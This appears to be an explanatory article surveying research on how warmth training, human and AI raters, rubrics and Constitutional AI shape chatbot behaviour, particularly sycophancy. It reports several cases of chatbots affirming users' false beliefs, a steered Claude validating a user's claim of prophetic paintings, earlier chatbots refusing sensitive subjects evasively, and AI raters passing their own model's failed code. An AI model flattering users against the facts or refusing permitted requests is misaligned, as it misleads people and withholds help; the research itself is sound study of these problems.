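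The conversations contained 3,667 answers by ChatGPT. GPT-4o rewrote each one with more empathy, informal language and validation, under instructions to keep the meaning and the facts exactly the same. A warm version of the egg answer might keep the correct cooking time and read, "What a lovely breakfast plan! Six minutes in boiling water will give you that soft yolk."

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train five chatbots on the rewritten answers: Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o. They tracked the change in tone with an older model, GPT-2, by comparing how likely it rated a text after words such as "My friend said" and after words such as "The stranger said". By this measure, the chatbots became much warmer during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off. Human raters also found the new answers warmer. The researchers compared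 each chatbot after two passes with its original version.

The tests had 500 questions each on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on disinformation such as conspiracy theories. The chatbots answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The original chatbots had error rates of 4 to 35%, depending on the test. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase, after adjusting for differences between chatbots and tests, was 7.4 points.

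The researchers also added statements to the questions. In some, the user expressed a feeling, described their relationship to the chatbot or said how much depended on the answer. In others, the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

| User's message | Extra errors by warm chatbots, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
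| With a statement about what is at stake | 7.4 |
| With a statement about the relationship | 6.6 |
| With admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.2 |
| With any of three emotions | 8.9 |
| With sadness | 11.9 |
| With a false belief | 11.0 |
| With a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Of the three emotions, only sadness clearly widened the gap. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

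The warm chatbots also made more mistakes on plain questions, where the user suggested nothing, so sycophancy explains only part of the 11 points for false beliefs. The gap on plain questions was 6.8 points in the analysis that produced the 12.1 figure. So roughly 4 of the 11 points arise because the warm chatbots give way to the user more often, and the rest come from lower accuracy in general. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tests, so it presumably refers to particular chatbots and kinds of message.

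### Was warmth the cause?

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the chatbots on a "cold" version of the same conversations, with direct, concise and emotionally neutral answers. The cold chatbots did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm chatbots throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. This is good evidence that the warm style caused the damage, not the conversations or the extra training.

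The control isn't perfect. The cold answers probably differed from the warm ones in more than warmth. The cold version of GPT-4o was also less stable in training, so the researchers had to use a lower learning rate for it than for the warm version. They used identical settings for the other two models.

Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers had slightly more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

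The warm chatbots did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except for Llama 8B, whose knowledge score fell by 8.6 points. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only these tests would probably have missed the problem.

Using a system prompt to tell a chatbot to be warm, rather than training it to be, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. When users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B.

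No human ranked answers in the experiment, so the results show that demonstrations alone can make a chatbot less accurate and more sycophantic. But no human wrote the warm answers either, so we can't tell from the results how often human demonstrators write this way. The researchers compared only 50 rewritten answers with the originals, so the rewriting may also have introduced errors they missed. Even if all 50 were faithful, up to about 6% of the full set, or some 200 answers, could have changed in meaning.

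It is also unclear how much this happens in products. Companies may use more careful training methods, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that messages combining a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question may be rare. But the researchers used a mix of ordinary conversations, and developers of companion chatbots may train on much more intimate ones.

### How true answers can teach a chatbot to make mistakes

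The warm demonstrations were supposed to contain the same facts as the originals, so they probably didn't teach the chatbots many wrong answers directly. More likely, the chatbots already associated warmth with agreement. People often soften the truth or avoid contradicting someone when they want to comfort them, and a model can learn this pattern from human writing in pretraining. Training it to write warmly then makes it more likely to agree too.

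Suppose a chatbot starts 20% of its replies to mistaken users with warm words. It accepts the mistake in 30% of the warm replies and 10% of the others, or 14% of all replies. Training on warm demonstrations then raises the share of warm openings to 90%. If nothing else changes, the chatbot now accepts the mistake in 28% of replies, even though every demonstration was accurate.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the association may also come from human raters having rewarded warmth over correctness when the two conflicted. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because all five chatbots had already been through post-training. Repeating it on base models would help, since any association there would have to come from pretraining.

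In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found a related connection inside a chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words and recorded its internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For each emotion, they averaged this activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. The resulting pattern, called an emotion vector, represents that emotion. The researchers stress that these patterns don't imply that the model feels anything.

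Steering means adding a vector to a model's activity while it writes. Steering Claude towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, while steering it away from them made it less sycophantic but also harsher.

In one test, a user said that their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally replied that people notice coincidences and forget the misses, and suggested sealing a dated painting in front of a witness. When steered towards "loving", it called the paintings a gift and encouraged the user to paint with hope. It rejected the belief more bluntly when steered away from "loving". When steered away from "calm", it swore at the user and diagnosed a mental breakdown.

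The steering result supports the idea that a warm tone and agreement are connected in the model, so that changing one changes the other. It doesn't show where the connection came from, because steering doesn't involve training the model. Sofroniew and colleagues expect models to learn about emotions in pretraining, since a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one and a model has to predict both. Post-training then teaches the model to write as one character, the assistant. For all 12 of the study's emotional test messages, which ranged from a child's first steps to a break-in, the "loving" vector was active just before the assistant's reply, which fits a general tendency to reply with empathy.

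The two studies also suggest different drawbacks of making a chatbot less warm. Cold training didn't make chatbots less accurate, but the steering results show that a chatbot can become unpleasant in ways that an accuracy test doesn't measure. Ibrahim and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists.

### Do raters prefer warm answers?

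In April 2025, LMArena used a language model to sort answers on its Chatbot Arena website into five categories of tone, from very negative to very positive (enthusiastic, cheerful and highly encouraging). The table shows how often visitors chose an answer with the tone on the left over one with the tone at the top.

| | Against negative | Against neutral | Against positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 78% | 64% | 55% |
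| Positive | 71% | 59% | – |
| Neutral | 64% | – | 41% |
| Very negative | 65% | 54% | 40% |

Neutral answers lost to answers in every other tone except negative. They lost even to very negative answers, a result Arena attributes to people who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and are disappointed when it won't.

These win rates probably exaggerate the effect of tone, because an answer with an unpleasant tone may also be a bad answer. In LMArena's example of a negative answer, the chatbot responds to a riddle in which Sally has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. It first lectures the user about an unnecessary word, then says that Sally has seven sisters, when she has one. A visitor could reject this answer simply because it is wrong.

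LMArena therefore estimated the effect of tone while controlling for the models' ability and for length and formatting. A very positive tone still helped and a neutral one still hurt, but the weight for a very positive tone was only 0.03, compared with 0.24 for length. The weights are comparable only if LMArena put the features on the same scale. Without the controls for length and formatting, the weight for a very positive tone rose to 0.04, so some of the apparent preference for cheerful answers was a preference for longer or more formatted ones. The number of emojis made almost no difference.

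The correction still changed the ranking of models. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both known for an expressive style, dropped, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose.

Emotional support is different from a cheerful tone. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured something closer to the warmth in the Oxford study in *Social Sycophancy*. They began with the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person tries to maintain in front of others. A chatbot can protect a user's face by validating her feelings, hedging its advice, suggesting ways to cope instead of ways to change the situation, or accepting her description of a problem without question.

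The researchers compared eight chatbots' answers to 3,027 requests for personal advice with answers written by people. They used a language model to judge which behaviours each answer showed. They then looked for the same behaviours in the ranked or scored answers to 1,404 requests for advice from three datasets.

| Behaviour | Chatbots | People | More common in preferred answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
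| Validating feelings | 76% | 22% | Yes |
| Indirect language | 87% | 20% | Yes |
| Suggesting only ways to cope | 53% | 17% | No clear difference |
| Accepting the user's framing | 90% | 60% | No clear difference |

The results fit the idea that raters reward emotional validation and that chatbots learn it from their rankings. Chatbots also accepted the user's framing much more often than people did, but the preferred answers showed no clear tendency to do so. The rankings don't readily explain that behaviour, so other parts of training probably contribute to it, and they may contribute to validation too.

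The comparison of preferred and rejected answers was simple, and a longer answer has more room for a comforting sentence. An AI rater judged the answers to 99 of the 1,404 requests. Much of the people's advice came from strangers on the internet, who may be less supportive than a friend would be, so it is not a standard of good behaviour.

In a better test, raters would choose between two answers that differ only in warmth, as researchers have done for lists and bold text. The test could use the 3,667 pairs of original and rewritten answers from the Oxford study. Choosing the warm version 60% of the time when both answers were right would show that raters like warmth. If they still chose it when only the neutral version was right, that would show that warmth can outweigh accuracy.

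### Feelings in users' prompts

When developers collect prompts from real users, they also collect the users' worries, anger and excitement. These feelings could affect the training data even if the demonstrators and raters stay the same. For example, a demonstrator may write a kinder answer to someone whose dog has just died, and a rater may prefer a kinder one.

There is some indirect evidence that emotion enters the training data. In the advice data that Cheng, Yu and colleagues studied, both people and chatbots validated feelings more often in answers about romantic relationships than in answers about other subjects. In Meta's audit of ranked answers, visitors to Chatbot Arena favoured agreement with valid claims more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. Neither result isolates the effect of emotion, because the subject of a conversation and the user's attitude can affect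 an answer in other ways.

Researchers know more about how emotional prompts affect finished chatbots than about how emotion enters the training data. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six standard tests, leaving the questions unchanged. One example was "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!"

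Accuracy usually changed very little. On school mathematics, the largest change across four models and six emotions was a drop of 1.8 percentage points. By comparison, paraphrasing the question lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points, which the researchers attribute to the change in wording. On medical questions, stronger wording such as "I am extremely sad" had much the same effect as "I am sad". Sentences written by four graduate students and by GPT-4o gave similar results.

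The effects varied more on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. The researchers also trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question. This gave more reliable gains than using the same emotion every time, so the differences between questions weren't all random.

In the Oxford study, by contrast, warm chatbots did worse than the originals, and sadness widened the gap from 7.4 to 11.9 points. That study used free-text answers, while Zhao, Yang and colleagues tested ordinary chatbots, mostly on questions with fixed options, which give no opportunity to comfort anyone. Both findings make sense if a user's sadness matters mainly when training has taught a chatbot to respond to it with comfort.

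Emotional prompts seem to have little effect on accuracy in ordinary question answering. Zhao, Yang and colleagues didn't test long conversations or open requests for support, where larger effects are more likely. They also didn't train any models, so their results can't show what happens when emotional prompts are part of the training data. To find out, a researcher could give demonstrators and raters the same questions with and without an emotional sentence, then train a separate model on each resulting dataset.

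### Could strained raters change the rankings?

A rater's choice could also depend on how she feels at the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and without conditions. This would be a change in one person's judgement, unlike a difference in background or values between raters. The paper suggests ways to test this hypothesis but contains no data.

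Let *p*₀ be the probability that raters in their normal state choose the comforting answer in a pair, *f* the share of judgements made under strain, and δ the change in probability that strain causes. The share of comforting answers chosen in the data is then

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\,\delta$$

Suppose raters normally choose the comforting answer 50% of the time, but 70% of the time under strain. If raters under strain make 30% of the judgements, raters will choose the comforting answer 56% of the time overall.

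More judgements give a more precise measure of what raters prefer, but they don't remove this shift. With 100 judgements, the margin of error is about ten points, so a developer couldn't tell a 56% preference for the comforting answer from an even split. With 10,000, the margin is about one point, and the developer could be confident that raters prefer the comforting answer.

Raters who work under the same conditions may also shift together. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This makes estimates less precise but doesn't cause the bias, since *f*δ is the same whether or not raters shift together. Shifting together could, however, hide the bias from a company that checks its raters by how often they agree.

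Reinforcement learning could then amplify the shift, as it can other small preferences. With β at 0.1, a chatbot that initially gave the comforting answer half the time would end up giving it 92% of the time.

All of these numbers are invented, and so is the direction of the effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk base their expectation on psychological research suggesting that people use their feelings as information when making judgments, and that distress makes them seek closeness and reassurance. But a tired or upset rater might lose patience with comforting answers and choose the shorter one, which would make δ negative.

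Nobody has measured how many raters work under strain. There is public evidence of psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful text. They may see violent or abusive material for hours with little support. There is much less evidence about people who rank chatbot answers. Strain could affect the rankings if these people also moderate or label harmful content, or if the conversations they rank are about abuse, violence or self-harm.

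### What would test the hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

- The more distressing material raters have seen, the more they prefer answers that validate the user unconditionally.
- Chatbots trained on strained raters' choices show this style most with users who describe trauma or loneliness, and least with neutral questions.
- Chatbots trained with different raters under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
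- With distressed users, affected chatbots offer more validation for each piece of advice or referral to help.
- When a message might express suicidal thoughts, affected chatbots more often offer emotional support and less often give a standard refusal.

Only the first prediction is about raters. Testing it requires records of who made each judgement, when, and what they had seen before, and companies don't publish these records. The other four are about chatbots' behaviour, which could have other causes. For example, a company might deliberately train its chatbot to comfort distressed users, which would produce much the same behaviour.

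The proposed pilot study would collect 3,000 answers from three versions of one Tülu 3 model, taken after successive stages of training, and check whether software can reliably measure features such as how early validation appears. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge, the study can't show whether any rater's state caused any differences between the versions.

Company records could provide stronger evidence. The hypothesis would become more plausible if raters' choices changed during a shift, or after a run of distressing prompts, and the change remained after controlling for subject, model version and instructions. Stable choices would count against it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions to detect inconsistent raters. A developer could also use these repeats to look for changes during a shift, by putting one copy early and the other late.

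An even better test would be an experiment that randomly assigns raters to read either distressing or neutral material, then has both groups compare the same pairs of answers. If distress made raters choose the comforting answer 70% of the time instead of 50%, about 90 independent judgements per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a rise to only 55% would take about 1,600 per group. The study would need ethical review because it could harm participants, particularly those with a history of trauma. A positive result would show that distress can change rankings, but developers would still have to find out how often their own raters are distressed while working.

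## Does replacing human raters with AI raters remove their biases?

Replacing human raters with AI raters removes some biases from the training data and adds others. AI raters tend to favour long answers slightly more than people do, and many also favour text from their own model or a related one. Developers can correct some biases, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. Most AI raters share other biases, so adding more raters does little to reduce them. The main advantage of AI raters is that they can follow written rules, which developers can read, test and change.

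### Ranking answers under written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an Anthropic chatbot to avoid harm without any human labels of harmful answers. In the company's earlier work, crowd workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the chatbot often refused to discuss sensitive subjects.

The new method has two stages. In the first, the researchers took a chatbot trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. They told it to criticise its answer and then rewrite it. They did this four times per prompt, each time using a principle picked at random from a written list of 16. They then fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers, together with the helpful chatbot's answers to ordinary prompts.

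In the second stage, this model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 harmful prompts. An AI rater, usually a base model, read both answers and a principle, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The researchers recorded the probabilities it gave to answers A and B. If these were 0.6 and 0.4, the reward model learned from the pair as though 60 out of 100 raters had chosen A. This worked much better than recording only the winner. When the AI rater reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the trained chatbot gave more extreme answers. The researchers therefore limited those probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6.

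In "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", AI raters replaced human raters only for the harm labels. The reward model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and reinforcement learning then proceeded as usual.

Crowd workers judged the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, without much loss of helpfulness. It was almost never evasive. But the comparison favoured the new method, because the workers were told to prefer answers that explained an objection to equally harmless evasive ones, while the older chatbot had learned from labels given before those instructions existed. New instructions to human raters might have produced some of the same improvement.

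AI feedback didn't prevent overoptimisation either. After too much training, the chatbot answered most harmful prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### Rubrics and automatic checks

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking an answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model reads a reference answer to a medical or scientific question and writes 7 to 20 criteria for that question, each with a weight. An AI rater then decides whether a new answer meets each one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for combining the verdicts:

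$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, which is negative for a fault, and *g*ₖ is 1 if the AI rater decides that the criterion applies and 0 if not. A rubric for the egg question might give 5 points for saying six minutes, 2 for mentioning cold water and −3 for irrelevant history. The short correct reply scores 1, and the one with three paragraphs on breakfast scores 0.7. The twelve-minute reply and the stray question both score 0.3 because they leave out the history. A developer who thinks 0.3 is too high can see which weights to change.

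For some tasks, such as mathematics and code, a program can replace the rater altogether. Lambert describes making ranked pairs without a rater by asking a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", asking again without that condition, and labeling the first poem as better. A program isn't biased toward long or confident answers, but it checks only what it was written to check, so wrong code can pass weak tests.

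*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that this approach depends on an answer that a program can verify. *Judging the Judges* (2026) says that no such check exists for open-ended medical or scientific questions. A program also can't verify whether a condolence letter is tactful or a story is good.

Olmo 3 (2025), which has the best-documented recent pipeline, combines AI raters with automatic checks. The public evidence on rubrics comes largely from research on smaller models. In *Autorubric* (2026), the AI rater cost about $12 over 50 steps of training a 4-billion-parameter model. The model's average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825, then declined as training continued. A check with a different AI rater was inconclusive.

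### Meta's rubric experiment

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for inappropriate agreement in their audit of human rankings. They also tested whether rubrics could teach a chatbot to agree too readily. They started with 3,602 values derived from a study of real conversations with AI. A language model estimated how likely each value was to encourage sycophancy. For the 200 strongest candidates, it also predicted whether a rater who cared about that value would prefer a sycophantic answer in 20 test cases. The researchers then chose 20 of the values most strongly linked to sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy, courtesy and social harmony.

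Claude Opus then wrote the rubrics, from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric favours answers that "validate" the user's views, and the social harmony rubric favours answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also has a "suppressed" rubric that favours the opposite. For courtesy, that means blunt honesty.

The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B on each of the 40 rubrics, and one more on a neutral rubric. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and another language model scored them from 1 to 5. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward *r*ᵢ with the others in its group:

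$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A positive result makes an answer more likely. If four answers score 4 and four score 3, the results are +1 and −1, the same as if the scores were 5 and 1. A rubric that scores agreeing answers slightly higher can therefore have as much influence on a prompt as one that scores them much higher.

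After 1,000 steps, the researchers tested each model on about 3,300 messages, using a separate grader that had notes on whether each user's claim was valid.

| Training step | Extra inappropriate agreement with emphasised rubrics, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

At the end, models trained on emphasised rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases on average, compared with 36.93% for suppressed rubrics and 37.89% for the neutral one. About two-thirds of the gap between emphasised and suppressed rubrics came from the emphasised ones raising the rate above neutral, and the rest from the suppressed ones lowering it. Emphasised rubrics led to more inappropriate agreement than suppressed ones for all 20 values, with the largest difference, 5.98 points, for supportiveness.

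Each rubric had only one training run, so a difference of one or two points between two of these models could easily be chance. Chance is much less likely to explain differences that went in the same direction 20 times and a gap that kept growing.

But the researchers had chosen the values to produce this effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values picked at random, emphasising some, such as "self-expression", increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising others, such as "realistic expectations" or "clinical precision", reduced it. They also tested only one small model and one training method, so we can't infer from the 2.95 points how much sycophancy rubrics cause in commercial chatbots.

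Some of the rubrics had obvious problems. The one for "user compliance" tells the rater to penalise any answer that corrects the user's claims, which a developer who read it would probably notice. The experiment also had no human raters, who might have rewarded agreement just as much if they had followed the same rubrics.

### Length and position

Several studies have had people and AI raters judge the same answers. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 AI raters with people on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) made a similar comparison for spoken conversations. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) examined how closely ratings of wordiness follow an answer's actual length.

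| Measure | AI raters | People |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the longer answer, Mikhailov and colleagues | 64.9% | 60.2% |
| Bias towards longer answers, *MTalk-Bench* | +17.3% | +12.9% |
| Correlation of rated wordiness with length, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* | 0.87 | 0.44 |

People have a length bias too, and the AI raters' bias was only somewhat stronger. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, the difference between human and AI judgements of overall quality disappeared when the two answers were of similar length and grew to 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. This doesn't show whether the people or the AI raters were right. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) points out that a gap between human and AI ratings can come from a bias in either, or from no bias at all.

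AI raters can also favour an answer because of where it appears. Mikhailov and colleagues showed each pair in both orders. On average, the raters chose whichever answer came first in both orders 15.0% of the time, and whichever came second 4.2% of the time. Only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap. The stronger models were much more consistent. Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same verdict 87.4% of the time, compared with 31.1% for a small Qwen model.

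The human raters in this study also chose the first answer more often on every criterion except safety, in 58 to 64% of the judgements that weren't ties. But they didn't judge the same pairs in reverse order, so we can't tell whether position influenced them or the first answers were better.

Position bias is the easiest of these problems to fix. A developer can show an AI rater the same two responses in both orders and record a tie if its verdict changes. This works less well with human raters because they might remember the first comparison.

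### Preference for their own text

An AI rater often scores answers from its own model or a closely related one, whereas human raters seldom judge their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Every model, including those whose answers were among the weakest, ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 positions.

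A model's preference for its own answers isn't always a bias, because those answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that simple comparisons can confuse bias with a real difference in quality. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer contains a comma or whether code passes a test. They counted how often AI raters passed answers that had failed the program's check.

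On the coding problems, most of the AI raters wrongly passed their own model's failed solutions more often than those of unrelated models. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass a failed solution if it was its own. It was also the most accurate rater on this test, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so both kinds of mistake in that ratio were fairly rare. On simple formatting rules, the raters' preference for their own model was small, and it was statistically clear for only two of the 12 models.

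AI raters favored themselves much more when they chose between two answers than when they marked one answer against a rubric. Developers who use AI raters to make ranked pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore use the format more prone to this bias. On a medical test with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11. The Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves.

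During reinforcement learning, all the answers being rated usually come from the chatbot in training, so an AI rater can't favour its own answers. It could still favour answers that resemble its own writing, and the chatbot would then drift towards the rater's style. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make a chatbot exploit its reward sooner, but they left the question for future work.

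### Errors that AI raters share

Using several AI raters helps most when they make different mistakes. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference without removing it. But the five best raters in Mikhailov and colleagues' study agreed with each other considerably more than with people, and their majority vote was slightly less accurate than the best single model.

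Those five models disagreed with the human verdict in 31 to 40% of cases. All five gave the same wrong verdict on 8.9% of comparisons. If their errors were independent, they would all be wrong together on only about 0.6%. In more than half of the cases where they gave the same wrong verdict, they agreed on a winner where the human rater had seen a tie. A chatbot trained on those verdicts would learn preferences that the human rater didn't have.

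The 8.9% includes some human mistakes, because one person labelled each pair and another reviewed the label. Some pairs are also harder for everyone, so raters tend to get the same pairs wrong. Even so, agreement among AI raters is weak evidence that they are right.

Human raters share biases too, but in a team of 40 contractors, individual habits partly cancel out. *Judging the Judges* observes that research on training with rubrics usually relies on a single AI rater. Any quirk of that model then affects every comparison.

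### Habits passed on through demonstrations

When a language model writes the demonstrations, the new chatbot learns that model's greetings, layout and word choices along with the content. If 40 people write equal numbers of demonstrations and one of them ends every answer by offering more help, the offer appears in 2.5% of the data. If a model writes all the demonstrations and ends 80% of them with the offer, the new chatbot learns to make it about 80% of the time. The models that imitated ChatGPT learned its habit of writing lists in this way.

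These habits may have started with human raters. In Bai and colleagues' first stage, a chatbot trained on human rankings for helpfulness wrote the demonstrations. The new model could therefore learn the raters' preferences about helpful answers from those demonstrations, before it had a reward model of its own.

Using the same model to write demonstrations and rate answers can hide the problem. Pombal and colleagues cite research in which AI raters favoured models trained on the raters' text. Such a rater may treat the habits it passed on as signs of quality. Sharma and colleagues measured how often models trained on other models' answers won comparisons, but not which habits the trained models inherited.

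### The case for written principles, and its limits

Human rankings rarely come with reasons. Bai and colleagues argue that even when developers publish tens of thousands of labels, nobody can work out their combined effect. A list of 16 principles, by contrast, fits on a page. When their chatbot became too preachy, the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, and its behaviour seemed to improve. With human raters, they would have had to write new instructions and pay for new labels.

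Written rules also make it easier to find the cause of a problem. OpenAI could only suspect that its contractors had taught InstructGPT to hedge. In Meta's experiment, anyone can read the sentence about avoiding corrections, delete it and train the model again.

However, a rater has to interpret a principle to apply it. Two people could disagree about what a wise and friendly person would say to a user who is wrong, and an AI rater decides based on what it learned in training. Claude Opus took "supportiveness" to mean validating the user's views, although a supportive friend might also point out a mistake.

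Asking the AI rater to explain its decisions didn't consistently make them more accurate. The explanations for its wrong verdicts were also usually clear arguments for the wrong answer. When Mikhailov and colleagues showed these explanations to people, readers could tell which answer the AI rater had chosen 87% of the time, but the explanation pointed to the right answer only 2% of the time.

People also still choose the principles. Bai and colleagues call theirs fairly ad hoc and think a wider group should develop future versions. An AI rater extends the judgement of whoever wrote its principles, much as OpenAI's contractors extended the judgement of its researchers. But AI rating involves far fewer people than rating by contractors, so fewer people can object when a principle gives a bad result.
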